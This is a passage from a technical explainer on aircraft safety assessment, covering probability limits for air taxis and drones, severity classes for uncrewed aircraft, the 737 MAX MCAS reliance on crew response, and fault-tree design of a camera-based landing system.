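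Tauszig also compares the limits with the risk of other transport. In simulations of flights within a city, a limit of 10⁻⁹ led to 0.83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ led to 8.3. The rate in the EU is 2.7 for cars, 0.23 for buses and 0.06 for airlines. The simulations covered only random system failures, whereas the EU rates include all causes. For conventional aircraft, operational causes are thought to make the total rate about ten times higher. If that held for air taxis, they would be about three times as dangerous per kilometre as cars, even with the 10⁻⁹ limit.

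EASA would have liked a stricter limit for commercial passengers, according to Tauszig, but analysis becomes difficult below 10⁻⁹. The limit therefore partly reflects what engineers can calculate, as well as what the public expects.

EASA meant the rules it issued in 2019 to be compatible with remote piloting and autonomy, but they did not yet address either (Aviation Today, 2019). The agency has continued to revise the supporting guidance, and its *Fifth Publication of Proposed Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2025), a consultation draft for aircraft that carry people, aligns the safety assessment with ARP4761A. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, June 2026) reported that the two agencies would hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

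A pilotless air taxi would still carry passengers, so injury to occupants could still be used to measure severity, and only the flight crew column of the severity table would no longer apply. EUROCAE left such aircraft out of its 2013 report because it expected them to need different safety objectives. Most work on severity for pilotless aircraft has concerned aircraft with nobody on board.

### Classifying failures with nobody on board

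An uncrewed cargo aeroplane has no occupants to injure and no crew on board to overload. Its remote pilot can have too much work but is not in danger. That leaves only the effect on the aeroplane as a measure of severity, and by that measure a crash in an empty field is as severe as the loss of a full airliner.

The airliner scale is little help in assessing harm to people below. FAA guidance on people outside the aeroplane mainly concerns ground crew and others near it during ground operations. According to EUROCAE, this used to be enough because rules that keep an aircraft's occupants safe also protect the people it flies over. When nobody is on board, engineers need to directly consider the people below and those in other aircraft.

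EUROCAE's report includes two attempts to rewrite the classes. One comes from STANAG 4671, NATO's 2009 airworthiness requirements for unmanned aircraft. The other is a June 2013 draft from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities. EUROCAE also proposes its own scale, numbered I to V, which does not necessarily correspond to the traditional classes.

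| Traditional class | NATO STANAG 4671 | JARUS draft | EUROCAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone | Could cause one or more deaths | I: people on the ground or in the air are hit |
| Hazardous | Controlled descent or forced landing that may destroy the aircraft, with no death expected | The same, or a large loss of safety margin, or loss of the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft | II: a near miss causes people stress |
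| Major | Emergency landing at a planned site, with no serious injury expected | Significant loss of safety margin and significantly more work for the remote crew | III: significantly more work for the crew or air traffic control |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | IV: slightly more work |
| No safety effect | No effect on safety | No effect on safety | V: no harm, stress or extra work |

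The NATO classes depend largely on how the aircraft comes down, which its designers can predict. EUROCAE classifies failures by what happens to people, and chose the phrase "physical hit" to avoid specifying the injuries, which depend on the aircraft. The JARUS draft has the lowest threshold for a catastrophic failure. A failure that could kill one person is catastrophic under that draft, but may be only hazardous on the airliner scale.

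The same failure of the cargo aeroplane can fall into very different classes on different scales. Suppose its link is lost, its camera system reports a total failure, and it comes down in an empty emergency area. This is hazardous under the NATO definition if the landing may destroy the aeroplane. EUROCAE does not count the loss of the aeroplane itself, so the failure is Class IV on its scale if the aeroplane can still keep away from other traffic, and Class I if it can neither keep its separation nor avoid collisions on the way. The undetected height error that brings the aeroplane down near the road is in the top class on all three scales.

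EUROCAE was also more lenient about single failures. It recommended that designers minimise the cases in which one failure could lead to a Class I event, and that regulators consider the probability of that failure. A low probability would rarely justify such a failure under the rules for airliners.

### A limit for deaths on the ground

Once engineers have defined severity by harm to other people, they need a limit for that harm. EUROCAE suggested one death on the ground per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, as an example. It supported the figure with the record of general aviation, which is mostly private and light aircraft. These aircraft crashed about once in 10,000 hours, and 2% of the crashes killed people on the ground:

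10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The result is twice the proposed target. EUROCAE calls the two figures consistent, which is fair as an order-of-magnitude comparison, but an unmanned aircraft that also killed people on the ground in 2% of its crashes would have to crash half as often as general aviation aircraft to meet the target. The calculation is also based on fatal crashes, while the target is based on deaths, so any crash that killed several people would widen the gap. A large cargo aeroplane would probably kill people on the ground in more than 2% of its crashes because it would strike a larger area.

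EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) still uses the same 10⁻⁶ target in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for approving drone flights according to their risk. The stated aim is for drones to pose no greater risk to uninvolved people than manned aviation does, and EASA refers to earlier JARUS work for the value. The target's presence in several documents is weak evidence that it is right, since they draw on related work and on similar comparisons with manned aircraft.

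A limit per flight hour also does not cap the total number of deaths. At 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour, a city with 100,000 hours of drone flights a year would average one death every ten years. With ten million hours, it would average ten deaths a year, and every operator could still be within the limit.

EASA has set stricter limits for individual failures in the riskiest drone operations. SORA grades operations from I to VI by how much assurance they need, and in 2024 EASA consulted on safety assessment for grades V and VI. EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on the proposal records that several commenters thought the catastrophic limits, such as 10⁻⁸ for grade VI, were arbitrary and too conservative compared with manned aviation. EASA replied that the limits followed from SORA's targets and the higher risk of these operations, and made no fundamental change. A limit of 10⁻⁸ is a hundredth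 of the 10⁻⁶ target, so 100 failure conditions at that limit would together reach the target if each would kill one person.

One commenter, S. Pizziol, objected that the proposal blurred the difference between losing control of a drone and killing someone. Pizziol said it would take about 1,000 losses of control to cause one death in grade III, but only ten in grade V. Even in the higher grades, a drone that came down in a controlled area might harm nobody. EASA answered that engineers should expect the loss of the aircraft in grades V and VI to kill at least one person "unless mitigations apply", and it added another scenario that they could consider non-catastrophic. This puts the burden of proof on the designer, which is reasonable where people are likely to be underneath.

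### City or open country

EUROCAE thinks the limit should vary with where an aircraft flies and how large an area it would hit. Its baseline example is an unmanned Cessna 172, a light aeroplane, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour for Class I events. If the aeroplane circles over a stadium, with ten times the usual number of people below, the limit tightens to 10⁻⁵. A 200-kilogram aircraft with less than a tenth of the Cessna's crash area could have a limit of 10⁻³. A ten-tonne aircraft with up to a hundred times the Cessna's crash area would need 10⁻⁶.

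EUROCAE uses a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour in airspace where pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding one another. The unmanned Cessna could meet this target with a limit of 10⁻⁴, because other pilots can see it and move away. A drone too small to be seen needs a limit of 10⁻⁷, because other pilots can't avoid it. The drone could therefore have a much stricter limit than the Cessna for collisions but a looser one for crashes.

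If a crash of the cargo aeroplane kills everyone in an area of 1,000 square metres, it kills four people in a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre. In open country with ten people per square kilometre, 100 crashes kill one person on average. To stay within 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour, an aeroplane that flew only over towns could crash no more than 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. One that flew only over open country could crash up to 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or 400 times as often.

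Most flights cross both towns and sparsely populated land. If the aeroplane spends three minutes of a one-hour flight over houses and is equally likely to crash at any moment, a crash kills about 0.21 people on average, and the limit is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. The limit for towns should apply to failures of the camera system, because it guides the aeroplane only on the approach, when the houses are below. The limit based on the route average would allow these failures about 19 times as often.

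Regulators could account for where an aircraft flies either when they approve the aircraft or when they approve its flights. If they certify only the aircraft, its manufacturer has to meet one set of limits wherever the aircraft will fly. EUROCAE recommended this approach in the short term because it matches practice for manned aircraft. It also suits the division of responsibility, since a manufacturer controls how often an aircraft crashes but not which route an operator chooses. But a single limit may be needlessly strict for surveying farmland and too loose for circling over a city, unless the regulator adds restrictions.

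For the longer term, EUROCAE preferred to certify the aircraft together with its operation, so that the limits reflect the people actually at risk and do not make low-risk flights uneconomic. One precedent is the European requirements for very light aeroplanes, which assume flight by day in good visibility. In a EUROCAE survey, working group members agreed that airworthiness and operations could not be completely separated for unmanned aircraft.

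A probability limit based on the operation is valid only if the assumptions about the route hold. New houses, a festival or an unplanned diversion can put people beneath the aircraft where the assessment assumed there were none. An aircraft that loses track of its position may also leave the empty area that justified its looser limit, so engineers would have to assess that failure as if the aircraft were flying over the most populated place it could reach.

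EASA's rules for vertical take-off aircraft are a compromise, with two categories instead of a limit for each route. According to International Airport Review, EASA linked the categories to the type of operation so that it could reserve the highest level of safety for commercial passengers and people in congested areas. Operating rules can then build on the safety level each aircraft has demonstrated. The scheme is crude, because one flight over a city puts an aircraft in the stricter category, but operators can apply it without estimating how many people live under each route.

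Whichever approach regulators choose, engineers should count the benefit of low population density only once. Suppose they reclassify a crash over farmland from catastrophic to hazardous because few people live there, which makes the probability limit 100 times looser. If they then multiply the crash rate by a one-in-100 chance of hitting anyone, they have counted the low density twice and allowed the aeroplane to crash 10,000 times as often as the catastrophic limit would.

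## Relying on a pilot to respond

Engineers may also put a failure in a milder severity class because they expect a pilot to recognise and correct it in time. They then grade the effects that remain after the pilot acts, such as extra work in the cockpit, instead of the crash that would otherwise follow. This is called taking credit for crew action. On Boeing's 737 MAX, such credit helped justify connecting a powerful automatic function to a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

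### When the FAA allows credit

The FAA asks engineers to check three things before relying on the crew to respond to a failure. The aircraft must provide the indication whatever the cause of the failure or the phase of flight. Pilots must recognise the indication. It must also be reasonable to expect them to complete the right action in time, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. Engineers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The flight manual must describe the action.

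The indication of a failure may be an alert or the aeroplane's own behaviour, such as buffeting. It must come while the crew can still prevent a catastrophe. Alerts can fail, so if a failure would be catastrophic without its alert, the combination of the failure and the missing alert must be extremely improbable.

If a crew action passes these checks, the analysis assumes the crew always completes it successfully, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the pilot responds. If pilots miss one case in 1,000, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the airliner limit. To meet the limit, they could miss no more than one in 10,000. Engineers would need about 30,000 simulator trials without a miss to demonstrate that with 95% confidence.

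The FAA therefore warns that crew action should not replace appropriate design. It wrote this guidance in 2024, after Congress told it to require manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. Boeing certified the MAX under the 1988 version, which also let manufacturers assume the crew would respond appropriately if systems and warnings were designed to minimise errors.

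### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

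Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric trim. The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, the original design could move the stabiliser by 0.6° out of a possible 4.2° nose-down. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low speed, so two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser to its full nose-down position. At 0.27° per second, a full activation lasted about nine seconds.

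Boeing classified an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in a wider range of conditions that airliners seldom enter. For the hazardous case, it multiplied the failure probability by one in 1,000, the assumed chance of being in those conditions, so a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, described this use of the figure as non-standard in its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

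The major classification meant that Boeing did not have to draw a fault tree for unwanted activation or give MCAS a second sensor input. KNKT concluded that a more severe classification should have ruled out reliance on one sensor.

The hazard class assigned to MCAS depended on how fast pilots were expected to respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react, and manufacturers appear to have adopted these figures as design assumptions. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by just over one degree, which a pilot was expected to manage. JATR found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance is also for test flights, where the pilot knows which malfunction is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer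 to respond, even when they expected the event.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would fully correct the trim each time.

The sources differ on how thoroughly Boeing re-examined the hazard after giving MCAS more authority. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and left its class unchanged. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated unwanted activation only up to 0.6°. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later software versions, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

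### What the crews faced

On both accident flights, the left sensor gave an angle much too high, by about 21° on the Lion Air aircraft and 59° on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft. The Lion Air sensor was misaligned, while the NTSB thinks a bird probably broke the vane off the other. MCAS responded to both readings as if the aeroplane were close to a stall.

The same false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers had moved the stabiliser directly without simulating a sensor failure, so the test pilots faced a trim problem without these other warnings.

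| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded stabiliser movement | The Lion Air accident crew did not identify it |
| They immediately trim away the extra force on the column | They pulled the column within seconds but did not always trim enough |
| The response takes no exceptional strength | The Lion Air first officer had to pull with 103 pounds of force; the limit for short efforts is 75 |
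| They follow memorised procedures | The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but with the stabiliser still pushing the nose down |

The pilots did not recognise the problem partly because they were trained to look for a stabiliser that runs continuously, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped when they trimmed and then started again. The Lion Air crew's manuals had no information about MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed to the cause, but a software mistake meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The design would have failed the FAA's check that an indication is provided.

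The Lion Air captain faced more than 20 activations in about six minutes and countered most of them. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trim the aeroplane needed, and the first officer applied too little. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault with a third pilot in the cockpit. They landed safely, but took three minutes and 40 seconds to use the cutout switches, 55 times the assumed four seconds.

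The crews reacted to the column force in a few seconds, so the FAA's usual question of whether pilots can respond quickly does not fully capture this failure. The mistaken assumption was that an ordinary crew would also work out the cause, or at least remove all the unwanted trim, every time and amid other alarms. Without that assumption, unwanted activation is catastrophic, and the ban on catastrophic single failures rules out a single-sensor design.

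A more reliable sensor would not have fixed the design. KNKT reports 25 false stall warnings on 737s in 17 years, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, over more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per ten million hours, which is a hundredth of the limit for a major condition but 100 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The sensor met its requirement, but the requirement was based on the wrong severity class.

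Boeing had studied a worse case, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. It considered this potentially catastrophic but too improbable to matter, and did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. JATR objected that studying only the worst case had hidden the danger of false readings from a single sensor.

The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and limits repeated activation. JATR also recommended that the FAA check whether any major condition that relies mainly on crew action could be catastrophic. The same check is useful for aircraft with a remote pilot.

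### Remote pilots and lost links

KNKT notes that the Lion Air pilots were reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS itself. Remote pilots usually feel no such force and cannot sense the aeroplane's motion, so they may not notice a failure unless a display shows it. Signal delay then reduces the time left to respond.

In the cargo aeroplane example, suppose the autopilot starts to descend again during a go-around, 60 metres above the ground, at five metres per second. If levelling off takes 20 metres of height, the pilot has eight seconds to respond. A pilot on board who needs four seconds to recognise the problem and three to react is just in time. A remote pilot with the same reactions is too late, taking nine seconds, if the picture arrives one second late and the command takes another second to reach the aeroplane.

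With these figures, the unwanted descent, classed as hazardous in the earlier table, is catastrophic with a remote pilot. A frozen position may also be catastrophic, because its hazardous classification assumes that the pilot notices it. Engineers must either reclassify both or add automatic safeguards, such as software that ignores landing positions during a go-around and detects a position that has stopped changing. Remote pilots remain a plausible safeguard against failures that trigger an alert and develop slowly.

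When one pilot supervises several aircraft, the FAA's condition that crew action must not jeopardise other safety tasks has to cover the whole group. Suppose one pilot supervises ten aeroplanes, each of which needs two minutes of help once an hour. Nine of them take up 18 minutes of every hour, so there is a 30% chance that the pilot is busy when the tenth needs help. If a storm affects all ten at once, the last one waits 18 minutes.

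In this arrangement, an announced total loss of the camera system is major only if the pilot is free to respond. If the pilot may be busy, engineers should classify it as hazardous, as in the link-lost case, unless the aeroplane can go around by itself and has enough fuel to wait. For the same reason, they should raise a partial loss of accuracy from minor to major, unless the aeroplane can abandon the approach and choose another runway.

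Supervisors also have to take over partway through a problem, as the Lion Air first officer did, so their displays need to show both the aeroplane's current position and what the automation has already done to compensate.

For an aircraft that has lost its link to the remote pilot, engineers must either reclassify every failure condition that relied on the pilot's response or provide an automatic response. This includes conditions classified as mild because the pilot could choose another runway.

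Keeping the milder classes because the link is rarely lost assumes that the pilot always catches a camera failure while the link works. It also assumes that camera failure and link loss are independent. If they are, and the camera fails once in a million hours while the link is down for one-thousandth of the time, the two coincide with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But hills may block the radio signal on the approach, and one electrical fault may disable both the radio and the camera.

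Boeing's use of a one-in-1,000 factor for unusual flying conditions is open to a similar objection. The FAA normally asks engineers to assign a probability of 1 to conditions that an aeroplane is designed to fly in, such as cloud. It is debatable whether a lost link is one of these conditions or a second failure. If an aeroplane is meant to keep flying without a link, the cautious choice is to assume that the link is already lost.

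### Reduced crews and automatic recovery

Airliners with fewer pilots pose the same problem in a milder form. In a study for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) examined the move away from two-pilot crews. They found that current safety assurance relies on handing control from an automated function to a human when something goes wrong. With a smaller crew, automation has to provide some of that protection. They also warned that the human and the automation may assess the aircraft's state differently, which would make a handover less reliable.

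EASA's 2025 study of reduced crews considered proposals for extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies the whole trip. The study concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that these operations would be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. The concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, the time a resting pilot needs to become fully alert, and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. This is a reason not to give one pilot the credit that engineers now give to two, though it does not prove that reduced crews are unsafe.

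Automatic landing systems could replace part of the missing safeguard. Garmin's Autoland, which is available on some small aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot cannot. In December 2025, it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after a loss of cabin pressure. Both pilots were conscious and let the system continue, so this was not a rescue of an incapacitated crew. To give such a system credit in an FHA, engineers would need to know how often it succeeds across many emergencies and how often it activates unnecessarily.

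### Pilots also cause accidents

There is a good case for removing pilots from some tasks. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint FAA-industry study that found human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents. Without a pilot on board, some failure conditions disappear, such as pilot incapacitation or a pilot applying too little trim. Alves and colleagues also see potential to improve safety by removing human errors.

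The Ethiopian crash can support arguments for or against relying on a pilot to respond. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. AIN (2022) reported that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to also include the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Even if recovery was possible, engineers need good reason to expect that ordinary crews will recover before they take credit for crew response.

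Even without a pilot, other people can make errors. Engineers can misjudge a severity class, and operators can load a faulty contingency plan. Automatically comparing the two sensors could have prevented the unwanted MCAS commands without the pilots' help, but someone had to recognise that the aircraft needed that check.

Accident statistics alone cannot show whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause, because they leave out most of the failures that pilots handle successfully. KNKT provides rare data on such failures. Boeing's records contained 27 cases of stall warnings during or shortly after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. The crews decided to return in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued in five, and the outcome of one was unknown. Most of these flights did not end in accidents, so a count of pilot-caused accidents would not reflect how the crews handled them.

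A fair comparison needs four figures, all per million flights of a similar kind except the third: the accidents that pilots cause (*a*), the failures from which they rescue the aircraft (*r*), the share of those failures that automation would handle (*q*), and the accidents that automation would cause (*n*). If automation does no better on the failures that pilots already fail to handle, removing pilots reduces accidents when:

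*a* > *r*(1 − *q*) + *n*

Suppose pilots cause 0.5 accidents per million flights and automation would cause 0.2. If pilots also rescue 100 flights per million, automation must handle more than 99.7% of those cases to be safer. If they rescue ten, it must handle more than 97%. Airlines could estimate the number of rescues from flight recorders and incident reports. Researchers could give the same failures to automation and to airline pilots in simulators, without telling the pilots what to expect.

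## Turning failure conditions into requirements on the design

When engineers cannot count on a pilot to catch a failure, the design has to make the failure rare or limit its effects. They work out how in the PSSA, starting from a failure condition and its probability limit. They propose an architecture (an arrangement of equipment and software) and calculate whether it could meet the limit. If it could, they use the calculation to set requirements on each part. If not, they change the architecture and calculate again.

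### A first design for the landing system

One of the cargo aeroplane's worst failure conditions is reporting a height 30 metres too great without warning. This is catastrophic when the link is lost, so it may occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. Suppose the engineers propose two camera channels, each with its own camera, computer and trained model. A comparator checks whether the two heights agree. If they don't, it withdraws the position and the aeroplane goes around.

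The engineers then draw a fault tree with "the autopilot receives a wrong height" at the top. Lines lead down from each event to its causes through gates. Below an AND gate, all the causes must occur to produce the event. Below an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent causes A and B, the probability of the event is:

AND: P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The last term of the OR formula is tiny when both probabilities are small, so engineers usually omit it and add the two probabilities. If equipment fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it fails within time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small.

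Suppose each channel gives a wrong height 10⁻⁵ times per hour. This figure is only an assumption. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that engineers have no broadly accepted way to establish failure rates for learned components. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both are wrong in a one-hour flight is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

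This is a tenth of the limit, but the design does much worse on another failure condition, the announced total loss of position. The comparator withdraws the position if either channel is wrong, so the tree for this condition has an OR gate, and the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With the link lost, the condition is hazardous and its limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the probability is 200 times the limit. Comparing two channels keeps wrong heights from the autopilot, but the aircraft loses its position more often. Engineers therefore need a tree for each serious failure condition, because a change that helps with one can make another worse.

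### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation for the wrong height assumes that the comparator works. If the comparator has failed without anyone noticing, one wrong channel is enough to cause a wrong height. The tree needs another branch in which either channel is wrong and the comparator has already failed.

The probability of that branch depends on the comparator's exposure time, which the FAA defines as the time from when an item is known to be working until it is next known to be working. Suppose the comparator fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If it tests itself before every one-hour flight, the branch has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If maintenance staff test the same hardware only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has failed rises to about 10⁻³ by the end of the interval. The branch probability then averages about 10⁻⁸ over the interval, ten times the limit.

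Exposure time can also be longer than the time a component is in use. The aeroplane needs its cameras only for the approach, but a camera may have failed at any point since its last test.

The FAA wants designers to add monitoring to eliminate, as far as practical, hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where they can't, it prefers automatic tests to scheduled maintenance. One accepted way to show that the exposure time is short enough is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below one in 1,000.

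Stricter rules apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. Designers must show that adding another safeguard is impractical. The hidden failure's probability must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and once it has happened, the probability of the remaining failure must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. With a test every 1,000 hours, the comparator would just meet the 1-in-1,000 limit. The design would miss the limit on the remaining failure, because the two channels go wrong at a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

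In an FAA example, two failures together cause a catastrophic condition. One is a hidden failure that occurs 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Staff check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 × 10⁻³. The other has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in a flight of two and a half hours. Their combined probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight is within the limit for a catastrophic condition, but the design still fails because the hidden failure exceeds a separate limit of 10⁻³. A check every 250 hours would bring it down to that limit. Without the limit on hidden failures, the fleet could have an acceptable average while some aeroplanes flew for months one failure away from catastrophe.

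### Failures with the same cause

The engineers next divide the limit of 10⁻⁹ among the branches of the tree. They might allow 10⁻¹⁰ for independent failures of both channels and 10⁻¹⁰ for the comparator branch. That leaves 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any common cause that makes both channels wrong at once.

Suppose 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both channels. The probability that both are wrong is then about:

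0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

This is a hundred times the limit and a thousand times the figure for independent channels. To stay within the budget, no more than one failure in 12,500 could have a common cause. Engineers can't show this from observed failures, because 95% confidence would require about 37,500 failures, none with a common cause, and collecting that many would take nearly four billion hours of operation.

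They have to argue for independence from the design instead. A known common cause counts as a single failure, so for a catastrophic condition they have to remove it however rare it is, and the budget covers only causes that nobody has found. The FAA divides the search into three studies:

- In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage or interfere with its neighbours. If both camera computers are in one bay, a single leak could disable both.
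- In a particular risk analysis, they study events from outside the system, such as bird strikes, lightning and burst tyres. If both cameras look through one window, a single bird could blind them.
- In a common mode analysis, they look for shared errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. One technician could misalign both cameras in the same way on the same day.

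Training data belongs in the common mode analysis. Two models trained on similar images will probably find the same scenes difficult. Suppose one approach in 1,000 has low sun on a wet runway, and neither model has seen enough images of this. Each gives a wrong height in 1% of these approaches and never in any others. Each model's overall failure rate is then 10⁻⁵ per approach, as before. But the probability that both are wrong is:

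0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

This is the same result as with the 1% common cause, even though the two models' errors are independent in low sun. If the models also tend to misjudge the same pictures in the same way, the figure could approach 10⁻⁵ and the second channel would add almost nothing, because the comparator cannot detect the error when both channels give the same wrong height. Using a different kind of model in the second channel may help a little, but it would not supply the images missing from the training data.

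The engineers therefore keep both cameras and add a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground with reflected radio waves. Software uses a terrain map to convert this distance into a height above the runway. If this check misses one in 1,000 of the cases in which both cameras agree on a wrong height, the probability of an undetected wrong height falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰. This moderately reliable check helps more here than a third, very reliable camera channel would, because low sun does not affect the altimeter.

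The engineers still have to look for common causes of failure. If the camera software takes the runway's width from the same airport survey used to make the terrain map, a mistake in that survey could cause errors in both.

The altimeter can also show which camera is wrong when the two disagree, so the aeroplane can continue with the other one. If the altimeter disagrees with both cameras, the aeroplane has to go around, even if the altimeter is the one that is wrong. As a fallback, the engineers have the aeroplane divert to a runway equipped for landing by satellite navigation. This lets them reclassify the announced total loss from hazardous to major, which relaxes its limit from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. They then update the FHA, because the new class is valid only while the fallback exists.

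### Writing the requirements

The calculations and the independence studies lead to several kinds of requirement. For the revised landing system, they could include these:

| Kind | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability budget | Each camera channel may report a height more than 10 metres too great no more than 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. | The fault tree uses this figure. |
| Independence | No single event or error may cause both cameras and the altimeter check to accept the same wrong height. | The tree multiplies their probabilities. |
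| Monitoring and warning | The comparator must withdraw the position within one second of a height disagreement of more than 10 metres, and alert the remote pilot. | The aeroplane needs enough height to recover. |
| Fallback behaviour | After a withdrawal, the aeroplane must go around without using either camera. | The cameras may both be wrong. |
| Development assurance level | The supplier must develop the comparator's software to level A, the most rigorous. | An error in it could let a wrong height through. |
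| Operating limit | The operator may not dispatch the aeroplane without enough fuel to reach a runway equipped for satellite landing. | The announced loss is major only if the aeroplane can divert. |
| Maintenance check | Every 500 flight hours, two technicians must check the cameras' alignment, one camera each. | One person could repeat the same mistake. |

An engineer or inspector can check whether each of these example requirements is met. "The comparator must be highly reliable" would be useless as a requirement, because nobody could show that a design had failed to meet it. The manufacturer has to pass the operating limit and the maintenance check on to the operator, because both depend on people who don't work for the manufacturer. The FAA makes essential maintenance checks a formal limitation on the aircraft's approval.

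### A PSSA for an air taxi

In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) carried out part of a PSSA for the eCRM-001, a notional electric air taxi based on a concept from Uber's air taxi project. The aircraft carries a pilot and four passengers, takes off vertically and flies for about 30 minutes at a time.

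The eCRM-001 has two flight control computers, one active and one on standby. Each computer calculates commands in a command lane and compares them with the results from a monitor lane. If the two lanes differ, the computer disconnects itself and the other computer takes over. Each wingtip rotor has two motors with separate controllers.

One failure condition is wrong or uncommanded lift from the wingtip rotors during take-off or landing. Peterson and colleagues classified it as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁶ for this class of aircraft, and calculated its probability per flight:

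| Cause | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Active computer's command lane fails after its monitor lane | (7.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 h) × (7.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 3 h) | 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Sensors give wrong data and nothing detects it | Assumed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Both motors on the left wingtip fail | (10⁻⁵ × 0.5 h)² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Both motors on the right wingtip fail | (10⁻⁵ × 0.5 h)² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

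The monitor lane has an exposure time of three hours, six times as long as the flight, because the computer tests it only at aircraft power-up.

The total is almost 900 times below the limit, but it depends heavily on a few choices. The assumed sensor figure accounts for 88% of the total, and Peterson and colleagues describe the equipment's failure rates as rough estimates. The choice of gates in their fault tree matters even more than the rates. In the tree, a gearbox failure contributes only if a computer has also failed. If a gearbox failure alone could produce the wrong lift, the two gearboxes would add 10⁻⁶ per flight and use up the entire limit.

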